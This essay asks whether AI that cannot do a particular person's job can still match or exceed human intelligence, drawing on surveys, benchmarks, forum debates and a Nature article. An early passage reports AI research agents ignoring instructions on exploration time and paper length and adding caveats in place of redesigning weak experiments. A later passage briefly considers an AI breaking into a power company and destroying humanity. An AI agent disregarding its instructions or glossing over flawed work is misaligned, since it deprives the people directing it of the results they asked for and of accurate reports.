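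The agents did all the engineering without human help, including running the experiments. But the graders gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and the writing was dense and unclear, though one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality.

Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' records to see what went wrong. The agents had proposed promising ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They ignored instructions about how long to explore and the paper's maximum length. They spent less than half of their $3,000 and stopped with hours left.

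The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents added warnings about the limits of their results instead of redesigning the experiments.

We can learn more about the agents' abilities from this than from most failures at a job, because the agents had enough access, tools and money, and more time than they used. They lacked the judgement to see that an approach wasn't working and start again. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software, had similar results, so the problem was probably not limited to one model or its software.

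There are good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on that question, and many human researchers new to it might have failed to write an acceptable paper in six days. Other AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one by the company Intology's system Zochi, which had human help preparing the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. They released the material from one of the two runs so that other experts could judge it, and they plan to repeat the study with newer models.

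### Every task or every occupation?

People's expectations of AI also depend on whether they think about tasks or jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey included questions about when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task and when all human occupations would be fully automatable. The table gives the combined forecasts.

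| | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which the chance reaches 10% (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Everything a nurse or a bricklayer does at work is a task, so machines that outperformed humans at every possible task could presumably do the work of every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

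Requirements such as a licence or clients' trust should not account for the difference, because the question was about when occupations *could* be automated, regardless of whether patients would accept a machine or a government would license one. Fitting the tasks together can't explain the difference either, because planning a month's work is also a task.

More probably, the two questions made the researchers think of different things. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, like the questions in most AI tests, while "occupation" suggests a colleague who keeps a project going for years. If so, the researchers asked about tasks may have forgotten how much "every possible task" includes, and 2047 may be too early by their own standards. Or those asked about occupations may have struggled to imagine a machine doing an entire job, even one whose parts they expected machines to master.

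Between the two surveys, the forecast date for occupations moved 48 years earlier and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. The forecast for occupations in particular is too unstable to rely on. The researchers gave these answers in 2023, before any of the test results described above.

This difference between forecasts is much like the gap between GPT-5.2's test scores of 71% and 2.5%. Asking about separate tasks usually gives a more favourable picture of AI than asking about complete jobs, and both pictures may be accurate for the same system.

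### Jobs change when AI can do them

Suppose a publisher employed a proofreader in 2022 to correct spelling, apply the house style and mark inconsistencies. By 2026, an AI system can do all of this as well as he did. The publisher keeps him, but he now decides which of the AI's corrections to accept, persuades difficult authors to make changes and takes responsibility for the final text. The system can't do his current job, but it could do the one he had in 2022.

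The proofreader is right if he says that AI can't do his job, but this doesn't show that AI has made no progress. He would also have been right in 2022, when the job was easier for a machine. To measure progress, we have to keep the list of jobs fixed, just as we would give pupils the same exam to find out whether they had improved.

Testing AI only on current jobs can completely hide its progress. For example, if AI could now do 30 of 100 jobs listed in 2022 exactly as people did them then, and employers had handed it all 30, people would hold only the other 70, none of which AI could do. It would score 30% on the old list and 0% on the current one. If it improved until it could do 60 of the original jobs, and employers handed those over too, it would still score 0% on the current list. Real employers adopt AI much more slowly than this, so it can probably do some jobs that people still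 hold. But the faster they adopt it, the larger the share of remaining jobs that AI can't do.

Some evidence suggests that jobs are already changing in this way. *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), by OpenAI and Upwork, reports that clients are asking freelancers for new combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work, so independent confirmation would be useful. If they are right, the projects in the Remote Labor Index will gradually become less typical of what freelancers do, but the index will still be a good measure of AI's progress because its projects stay the same.

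A fixed list of jobs also has a drawback, because success at an old job may prove little about intelligence. Before electronic computers became common, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations by hand. A pocket calculator can do most of what they did, but nobody thinks it is as smart as they were.

### Predicting who will lose work

Economists who want to know whether AI will put people out of work have good reason to look at whole jobs, because a company that can hand over nineteen of a worker's twenty tasks to AI still needs someone for the twentieth. Mertens and colleagues accept that their results don't imply that occupations will all disappear if AI can do their written tasks. They expect companies to reorganise many jobs so that AI does some of the work and people do the rest.

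We also can't tell from the number of automated tasks what will happen to wages. Mertens and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson, which found that the effect on wages depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work may require more skill and pay better. Pay may fall if AI takes over the hardest parts, because more people can do what remains.

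Freelance projects are particularly good evidence of whether AI can replace a worker, because the client is buying the whole project. If AI can complete it to the client's satisfaction, the client has little reason to hire a freelancer. An AI that can do only one part, such as drawing the floor plan for a building, may just help the freelancer finish sooner.

But people can also lose work to a system that can't do their job. Suppose ten people at a company each spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI can do, and the company can separate these from the rest. The remaining work is enough for only four people. AI can't do any of the ten jobs, yet the company could cut six of them. It would need all ten again, however, if lower prices brought in two and a half times as much business. To predict the number of jobs, we need to know about demand as well as AI's abilities.

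A technology can also remove the need for a job. Digital cameras put many people who developed film out of work, although no digital camera can develop film. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that new technology often transforms a whole process, so tests of whether a machine has reached human level may not predict whether it will replace people.

Companies may also decide not to use a system that could do the work. The MIT study gave the models all the information they needed, but Mertens and colleagues note that collecting it in a real company can be difficult, expensive or illegal. A system's failure for these reasons still helps predict employment, because the employer needs a person whether the system lacks judgement or only permission to read the files.

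## Which claims that AI is as smart as humans does the job argument refute?

An AI system that cannot do a bookkeeper's job is not better than the best bookkeepers. It could still be as intelligent as the bookkeeper's neighbour, who cannot do the job either. Whether the failure matters depends on what someone has claimed about the system. People who say that AI is as smart as humans, or smarter, may mean any of these:

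- It is better than the best humans in practically every field.
- It is better than a typical person at most tasks.
- It has as much general intelligence as one human.
- It can replace workers.

The first is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

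### What one failure does to each claim

Suppose a company gives an AI system the same files, training and access as a new bookkeeper. The system handles routine entries well but keeps losing track of disputed invoices, and after three months the company hires a person instead. The system's failure was cognitive, because it lacked only the ability to keep track of unresolved work.

This counts directly against the claim that a system is superintelligent, because a system that does worse than an ordinary bookkeeper can't be much better than the best one. "Practically every field" allows a few exceptions, and bookkeeping could be one of them if the system's only trouble were with one kind of handwritten receipt. But lawyers, doctors and managers also have to keep track of unfinished business, so a system that does this badly would probably fall short of the best humans in many fields.

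The failure hardly affects the claim about a typical person. Suppose we thought the system was better than a typical adult at 700 of 1,000 tasks, and that bookkeeping involves 20 of the 1,000. Most adults have never kept a company's accounts, so the system may be ahead of them even at these 20. If it were behind at all 20, it would still lead at 680 or more. It would have to be behind at every task in at least ten such jobs, with no tasks in common, before it stopped leading at most of the 1,000.

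An AI system's failure at bookkeeping is also weak evidence about whether it is as generally intelligent as one human, since plenty of intelligent people would make bad bookkeepers. The cause of the failure may be stronger evidence. If the system lost track of invoices because it couldn't remember anything from one day to the next, it would lack an ability that nearly every adult has. That would be a reason to doubt its general intelligence, but we could have found the same problem by asking it to recall a shopping list the next day.

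The system can't replace this bookkeeper if replacing someone means doing their whole job. Anyone who claims that AI could replace half of all office workers has to leave bookkeepers out of that count.

A system might keep the accounts perfectly and still be unable to replace the bookkeeper, because the law requires a licensed person to sign them or because the receipts arrive in a box and it has no hands to open it. We would learn nothing about its mind from either obstacle.

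| Claim | The AI loses track of invoices | The AI lacks a licence or a body |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best humans in practically every field | Strong evidence against | No evidence |
| Better than a typical person at most tasks | Very weak evidence against | No evidence |
| As generally intelligent as one human | Weak evidence against, depending on the cause | No evidence |
| Able to replace this worker | Refuted | Refuted |

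The last column assumes that the first three claims are about mental abilities, but some well-known standards for AI also include physical ones. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car and have a fight. A system without a body fails that standard no matter how clever it is.

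### One person or all the experts

People often argue about whether AI is smarter than humans without specifying which humans. The table shows three fictional specialists and an AI system. Suppose anyone who scores at least 8 in a field can work in it.

| | Accounting | Law | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Engineer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
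| AI system | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Best human in each field | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

All three specialists are right that the AI can't do their job, but it is better than each of them in two of the three fields. The accountant scores higher overall only if accounting gets more than five-sevenths of the weight. With a hundred fields and a hundred such specialists, the AI would beat each of them in 99 fields without being the best in any. So even if AI could not do the job of any worker in a country, it might still be better than each of them at almost everything else.

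The AI in the table isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his standard is the best human in each field. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book on superhuman AI and uses a different standard. It counts an AI as smarter than human if the AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems, among other things. A system could meet that standard by being very good at everything without being the best at anything, so a specialist's remark about their own job would not refute the claim that the system is smarter than human in this sense.

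A team of experts can also do things that none of its members could do alone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that treats matching people's combined abilities as a separate stage. A machine first reaches the ordinary human level, then matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and then far exceeds it. If a system can't do what a hospital does, it has failed to match a team, but that is no reason to think it is less intelligent than a nurse.

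Bostrom does not regard companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they can do many things that no individual can. He says that they are not intellects, and that they are much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. (The version that Bostrom (1997) wrote a few months earlier has the same definition without this remark.)

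His definition allows a superintelligence to be a group of networked computers, which makes it harder to decide what to compare. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model on one project, it would be fairer to compare them with a thousand people than with one. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) doubts that there is any natural way to count AI systems. For example, it is unclear whether two conversations with the same model belong to one agent or two. A tester can settle this for a particular comparison by saying how many copies may take part.

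Another commenter there objects to comparing AI with individuals. A person with a machine's memory, data and energy would presumably do at least as well as the machine, so the commenter suggests comparing AI with a human who needs the same energy and space. Otherwise, the commenter says, it is like comparing a cannonball with a bird and concluding that we have achieved flight. That comparison makes sense if we want to measure how efficiently a system uses resources. But we don't normally rate a person as less intelligent for having a good memory, and an agent that uses a lot of energy to solve a problem has still solved it.

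### Founding a billion-dollar company

In an exchange on LessWrong, one writer argued that language models were not yet AGI. For example, the writer said, they were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. If people were like these models, we could do small parts of running a company, but angels or some other intelligent beings would repeatedly have to give us tasks and keep the project on track.

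Another participant called this an insane standard for AGI, since very few humans can build such a company, and those few need years. The first writer replied that it was only an example, meant for people who look at very hard exam questions and wonder what AI would have left to learn once it could answer them. The writer wanted an example obvious enough to show them how much was left.

Some humans have built billion-dollar companies, so a system that can't is not better than the best humans at business. But that failure is almost no evidence about whether the system is as intelligent as an ordinary human. Suppose one adult in 100,000 could build such a company. An agent of ordinary human intelligence would then fail 99.999% of the time and a thermostat would always fail, so the thermostat is only 1.00001 times as likely to fail.

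The second participant agreed that an AGI should be able to work out things it doesn't already know. But people differ greatly in this ability. A genius might read an explanation of basic calculus and work out how to solve a differential equation, while an average person would not. Most people have some of this ability, but hardly anyone has as much as the billion-dollar example requires.

An easier version of the same task would be a better test. Suppose that 80% of adults could run a market stall for a month after some training, but only 10% of agents that can't keep a project on track could. Failure would then be 90/20, or 4.5, times as likely for such an agent as for an adult. The easier task would also test the writer's more interesting suggestion, that the models needed someone to keep stepping in. Most human employees also have managers who assign them tasks, so the tester would have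 to allow the AI as much help as an ordinary stallholder gets.

### Above average or above everyone

The developer made the remark about his job in response to a December 2025 LessWrong post, which argued that weakly superhuman AI was already here. The post criticized people for redefining each term as soon as a machine satisfies it. According to the post, a program that could both play chess and talk about its game would have counted as AGI in 2010, and language models could do this by about 2021.

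The post treats human intelligence as the normal amount and calls anything above it "super". As evidence, it cites a chart on which the latest models had by then scored above 100 on every IQ test. It also mentions the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120 and AI could solve about half the problems. The same models could also program, write poetry and play chess.

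A commenter replied that superintelligence had never meant above-average intelligence, since the commenter would then qualify as a superintelligence. About half of all people would also qualify under that definition. Another commenter quoted Bostrom's definition, which the models did not meet.

The author made a better argument when replying to someone who said they would not call great mathematicians superintelligences. The author said that a great mathematician may be no better than the rest of us at composing a fugue or discussing Schopenhauer, whereas language models are good at a wide range of things. This supports the claim that AI was already better than a typical person at most tasks, and the developer's remark does almost nothing to refute it. The IQ scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because such tests can work differently for machines, but the range of things the models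 could do is real evidence.

The complaint about changing definitions is partly fair. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also note that people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of human intellect once machines had mastered it. But there may be a good reason for the change. People once took chess as a sign of intelligence because they expected anything that played well to be good at much else, and Deep Blue showed otherwise. We may reasonably drop a test that turns out to be poor evidence, though it would be less reasonable to give someone a definition to meet and then change it once they met it.

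### The claim in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the claim that AI is as smart as one human in their *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account, published by the University of California, they don't require an AI to be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or exceed human abilities. Chen points out that no individual human knows everything or can solve every problem, and concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

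They look for evidence at three levels: ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test; expert work, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think AI has reached the first two and doesn't need to reach the third, because hardly any humans do.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one five-minute Turing test from 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. A LessWrong commenter who went through the data reported that people began to do better than the model when they got seven or eight replies, and that in some of the model's wins the real human had barely answered. Expert problem-solving is stronger evidence because a few lucky minutes of conversation can't produce it.

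Chen and colleagues also reject tests of intelligence based on profitability. Companies may want perfect reliability or instant learning, but we don't demand these of a person before calling them intelligent. If Chen and colleagues are right, the job test doesn't affect their conclusion.

Their starting definition is more vulnerable to the job argument. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes it as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." This could mean the tasks that one particular person can do, or all the tasks that at least one human can do. Suppose humans can do 1,000 cognitive tasks between them, each adult can do 200 of them, and an AI can do 700. If "a human" means any human, the AI can do 70% of the tasks, which isn't almost all. If it means one person, the result depends on which 300 tasks the AI can't do. If those are spread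 evenly, the AI can do only about 140 of that person's 200 tasks, which isn't almost all either, even though it can do three and a half times as many tasks as the person.

So an AI could fail this definition and still have a much wider range of abilities than any human. The definition concerns whether the AI can do what a person can do, while the conclusion compares how much general intelligence each has. A job whose cognitive tasks the AI can't do is therefore stronger evidence against the AI meeting the definition than against the conclusion. Google DeepMind's description of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, also doesn't specify which humans it means, though "most" is easier to satisfy than "almost all".

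Judging is a good example of such a job. The philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter reports that legal scholars find language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written decisions, and judges often have reasons that they don't write down. If the scholars are right, AI isn't better than the best judges. But law students are human too, and they clearly have general intelligence.

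Philosophers who replied to the article raised other problems. Daniel Story observed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it biased to require a body. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system without a body lacks some of the abilities in the definition. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem by leaving motor control out of the definition. Their example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent, is a good reason to do so. But as Will Conner pointed out, Hawking still had a body and goals of his own.

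Conner thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt its behaviour to reach them. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it gave accurate answers but only when asked, would be intelligent without starting anything on its own. They are right that giving accurate answers doesn't require initiative, but Conner could say that an oracle has only part of what we mean by general intelligence. The dispute matters for jobs that involve deciding what needs doing. If Conner is right, a system that fails at these jobs because it never sets itself a goal lacks a part of general intelligence that every ordinary adult has.

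They also disagree about learning. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled, but someone who means "quicker to learn" by "smarter" will rank the second player higher. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher, adds that children learn language from very little compared with the text a language model needs, so the two probably learn in different ways. This difference matters in practice to a company that needs its staff to follow new rules within days.

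Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, a gigantic table that listed a good answer to every possible question would behave intelligently, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. When a person gives good answers, we also know that a human brain produced them, which makes intelligence a better explanation. Maudlin would not call the table intelligent even if it did every job in the economy. His objection, if it is sound, applies however well AI does people's jobs, so he does not need the job test.

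Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, similarly objects to treating people and language models as two equally mysterious systems. Even if we don't know in detail how human thought works, we may still know how the machines we built work. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, says we don't understand why such systems turned out to be so capable. Both can be right, since we may know how a model was trained without knowing how it solves a particular problem.

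*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the reply closest to the job test. It is a longer version of their response in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that good test results don't establish such competence. As evidence, they say the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it.

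These figures come from work published between 2023 and 2025, and AI has since become much better at paid work. Even current figures would be weak evidence, because a firm may get no return from AI if it can't get its data into the system or its staff don't use it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find such results hard to reconcile with general intelligence, but a firm could also get no return from hiring a thousand intelligent people.

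Their other evidence is about how models think. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. This is a better objection to the claim about one human, because knowing when to be unsure is useful in almost everything people do. Newer models may have improved, and people are often overconfident too, but a tester could check both without considering anyone's job.

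### Do the claims need a single scale?

*Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* objects to charts that show AI passing a chimpanzee and then a human in intelligence. One of its examples was Gemini's failure to write a text of exactly 269 words, but a reader reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had done it. The post's author replied that the task had never been especially hard, and that they had been surprised that a model could be as good as an expert at one thing and useless at another.

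Another reader defended the charts. They expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so a single line would show the overall trend well enough. A line does work at the start and end of that period, when one side is better at almost everything. It misleads us in between, when each is better at some things, and most current arguments about whether AI is smarter than people are about this middle period.

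Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They call AI a "strange intelligence", which may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few humans would make. Image-recognition programs, for example, may confuse a strawberry with a poodle because they respond to features that people can't see. People also make odd mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions, but we don't take these as proof that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that strange failures at one or a few tasks don't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a system has a broad set of human abilities.

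Both conclusions are reasonable, but the first doesn't require rejecting a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that if intelligence were one-dimensional, a single terrible mistake would show that a system was nowhere near our level. But a person with a high g score can do worse on a particular test than a person with a low g score. So one failure would be inconclusive even if every agent had an exact place on a single scale.

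Rejecting the scale doesn't rule out all four claims, either. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense outperforms people in practically every field, so we could recognise one without adding up its scores. We can also count the tasks at which an AI beats a typical person, or ask whether it can replace a bookkeeper. Only the claim about general intelligence seems to need a scale, and Chen and colleagues could avoid one by setting a minimum range of abilities and checking whether both people and AI reach it. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

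### The power to act

Some people think the argument over these words distracts from what AI can do. In the discussion of the December 2025 post, one commenter said that people had invented terms such as "superintelligence" to describe the danger of an AI that could outsmart us in the areas that lead directly to power. The commenter said that applying such terms to the models of the time would make that danger harder to discuss. Another commenter preferred to ask whether an AI could do a remote worker's job with the oversight and background information that a human contractor gets, and whether it could destroy humanity if it wanted to.

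The job test applies to the first question but not the second. To be dangerous, a system needs only the abilities its plan requires. If breaking into a power company's computers takes skill at programming, deception and planning, a system that has all three can do it even if it is bad at bookkeeping. Someone who feels safe because AI can't do their job would have to show that causing harm requires the ability AI lacks.

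Power doesn't follow from intelligence, though. An oracle that answers every question correctly but has no access to anything depends on other people to act on its answers. So it makes sense to ask about power separately, especially when deciding what access to give a system. In the exchange about the billion-dollar company, the second participant likewise thought that AI which solved problems only as well as ordinary smart people could have very bad consequences if it also had other abilities. But what an AI could destroy doesn't show whether it is smarter than a person.

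### A claim that can be checked

The December 2025 post also told its readers that the latest models were almost certainly smarter than they were, unless they happened to be geniuses with many talents. As it stands, nobody could check this, because it doesn't say what the models and the readers would have to do. GPT-5 was one of the models it praised, and a version of the claim about that model might be:

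"GPT-5 does better than at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen adults. Doing better than an adult means producing the better work on at least 26 of 40 mental tasks, with the same tools and time limits."

The details have to be fixed before the test.

| Part of the claim | Choice |
|---|---|
| AI system | One copy of GPT-5 for each task, with OpenAI's standard software |
| Tasks | 36 that take about an hour and 4 that take a day, drawn at random from a published list of everyday and office work |
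| Human comparison group | 100 adults chosen at random from one country, who are paid for their time |
| Tools allowed | A web browser and office software, with no help from other people or other AI systems |
| Standard of success | Two graders compare the work without knowing who did it, and the AI wins only if both prefer it |

The list might include checking a phone bill, learning the rules of a new board game and planning a family's move to another city. Each adult would need about 68 hours, or just under two working weeks. At $25 an hour, the test would cost $170,000 in wages, not counting the graders' pay.

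The threshold of 26 allows for luck. If GPT-5 and an adult were equally likely to win each task, GPT-5 would win at least 26 of 40 only about 4% of the time. The claim requires GPT-5 to beat 95 of the 100 adults, which allows for the exceptional people whom the post left out. If it beat only 70, the claim would be false, but we could reasonably say that GPT-5 did better than most adults at this kind of work.

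Someone could still object to the mix of tasks on the list. Suppose the AI wins 90% of the hour-long tasks against a typical adult but only 30% of the day-long ones. It would win about 34 of the 40 tasks on the list above, but only about 18 if the list had 10 hour-long tasks and 30 day-long ones. People who disagree about the result would then at least know that they disagree about how much long tasks should count.

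A software developer who took part might lose to the AI on 30 tasks and still be right that it can't do their job. To test whether AI is better than the best humans, the organisers would have to replace the random adults with a leading expert for each task and test many more fields. If the developer was the software expert and won, that would be direct evidence against the claim that AI is better than the best humans.
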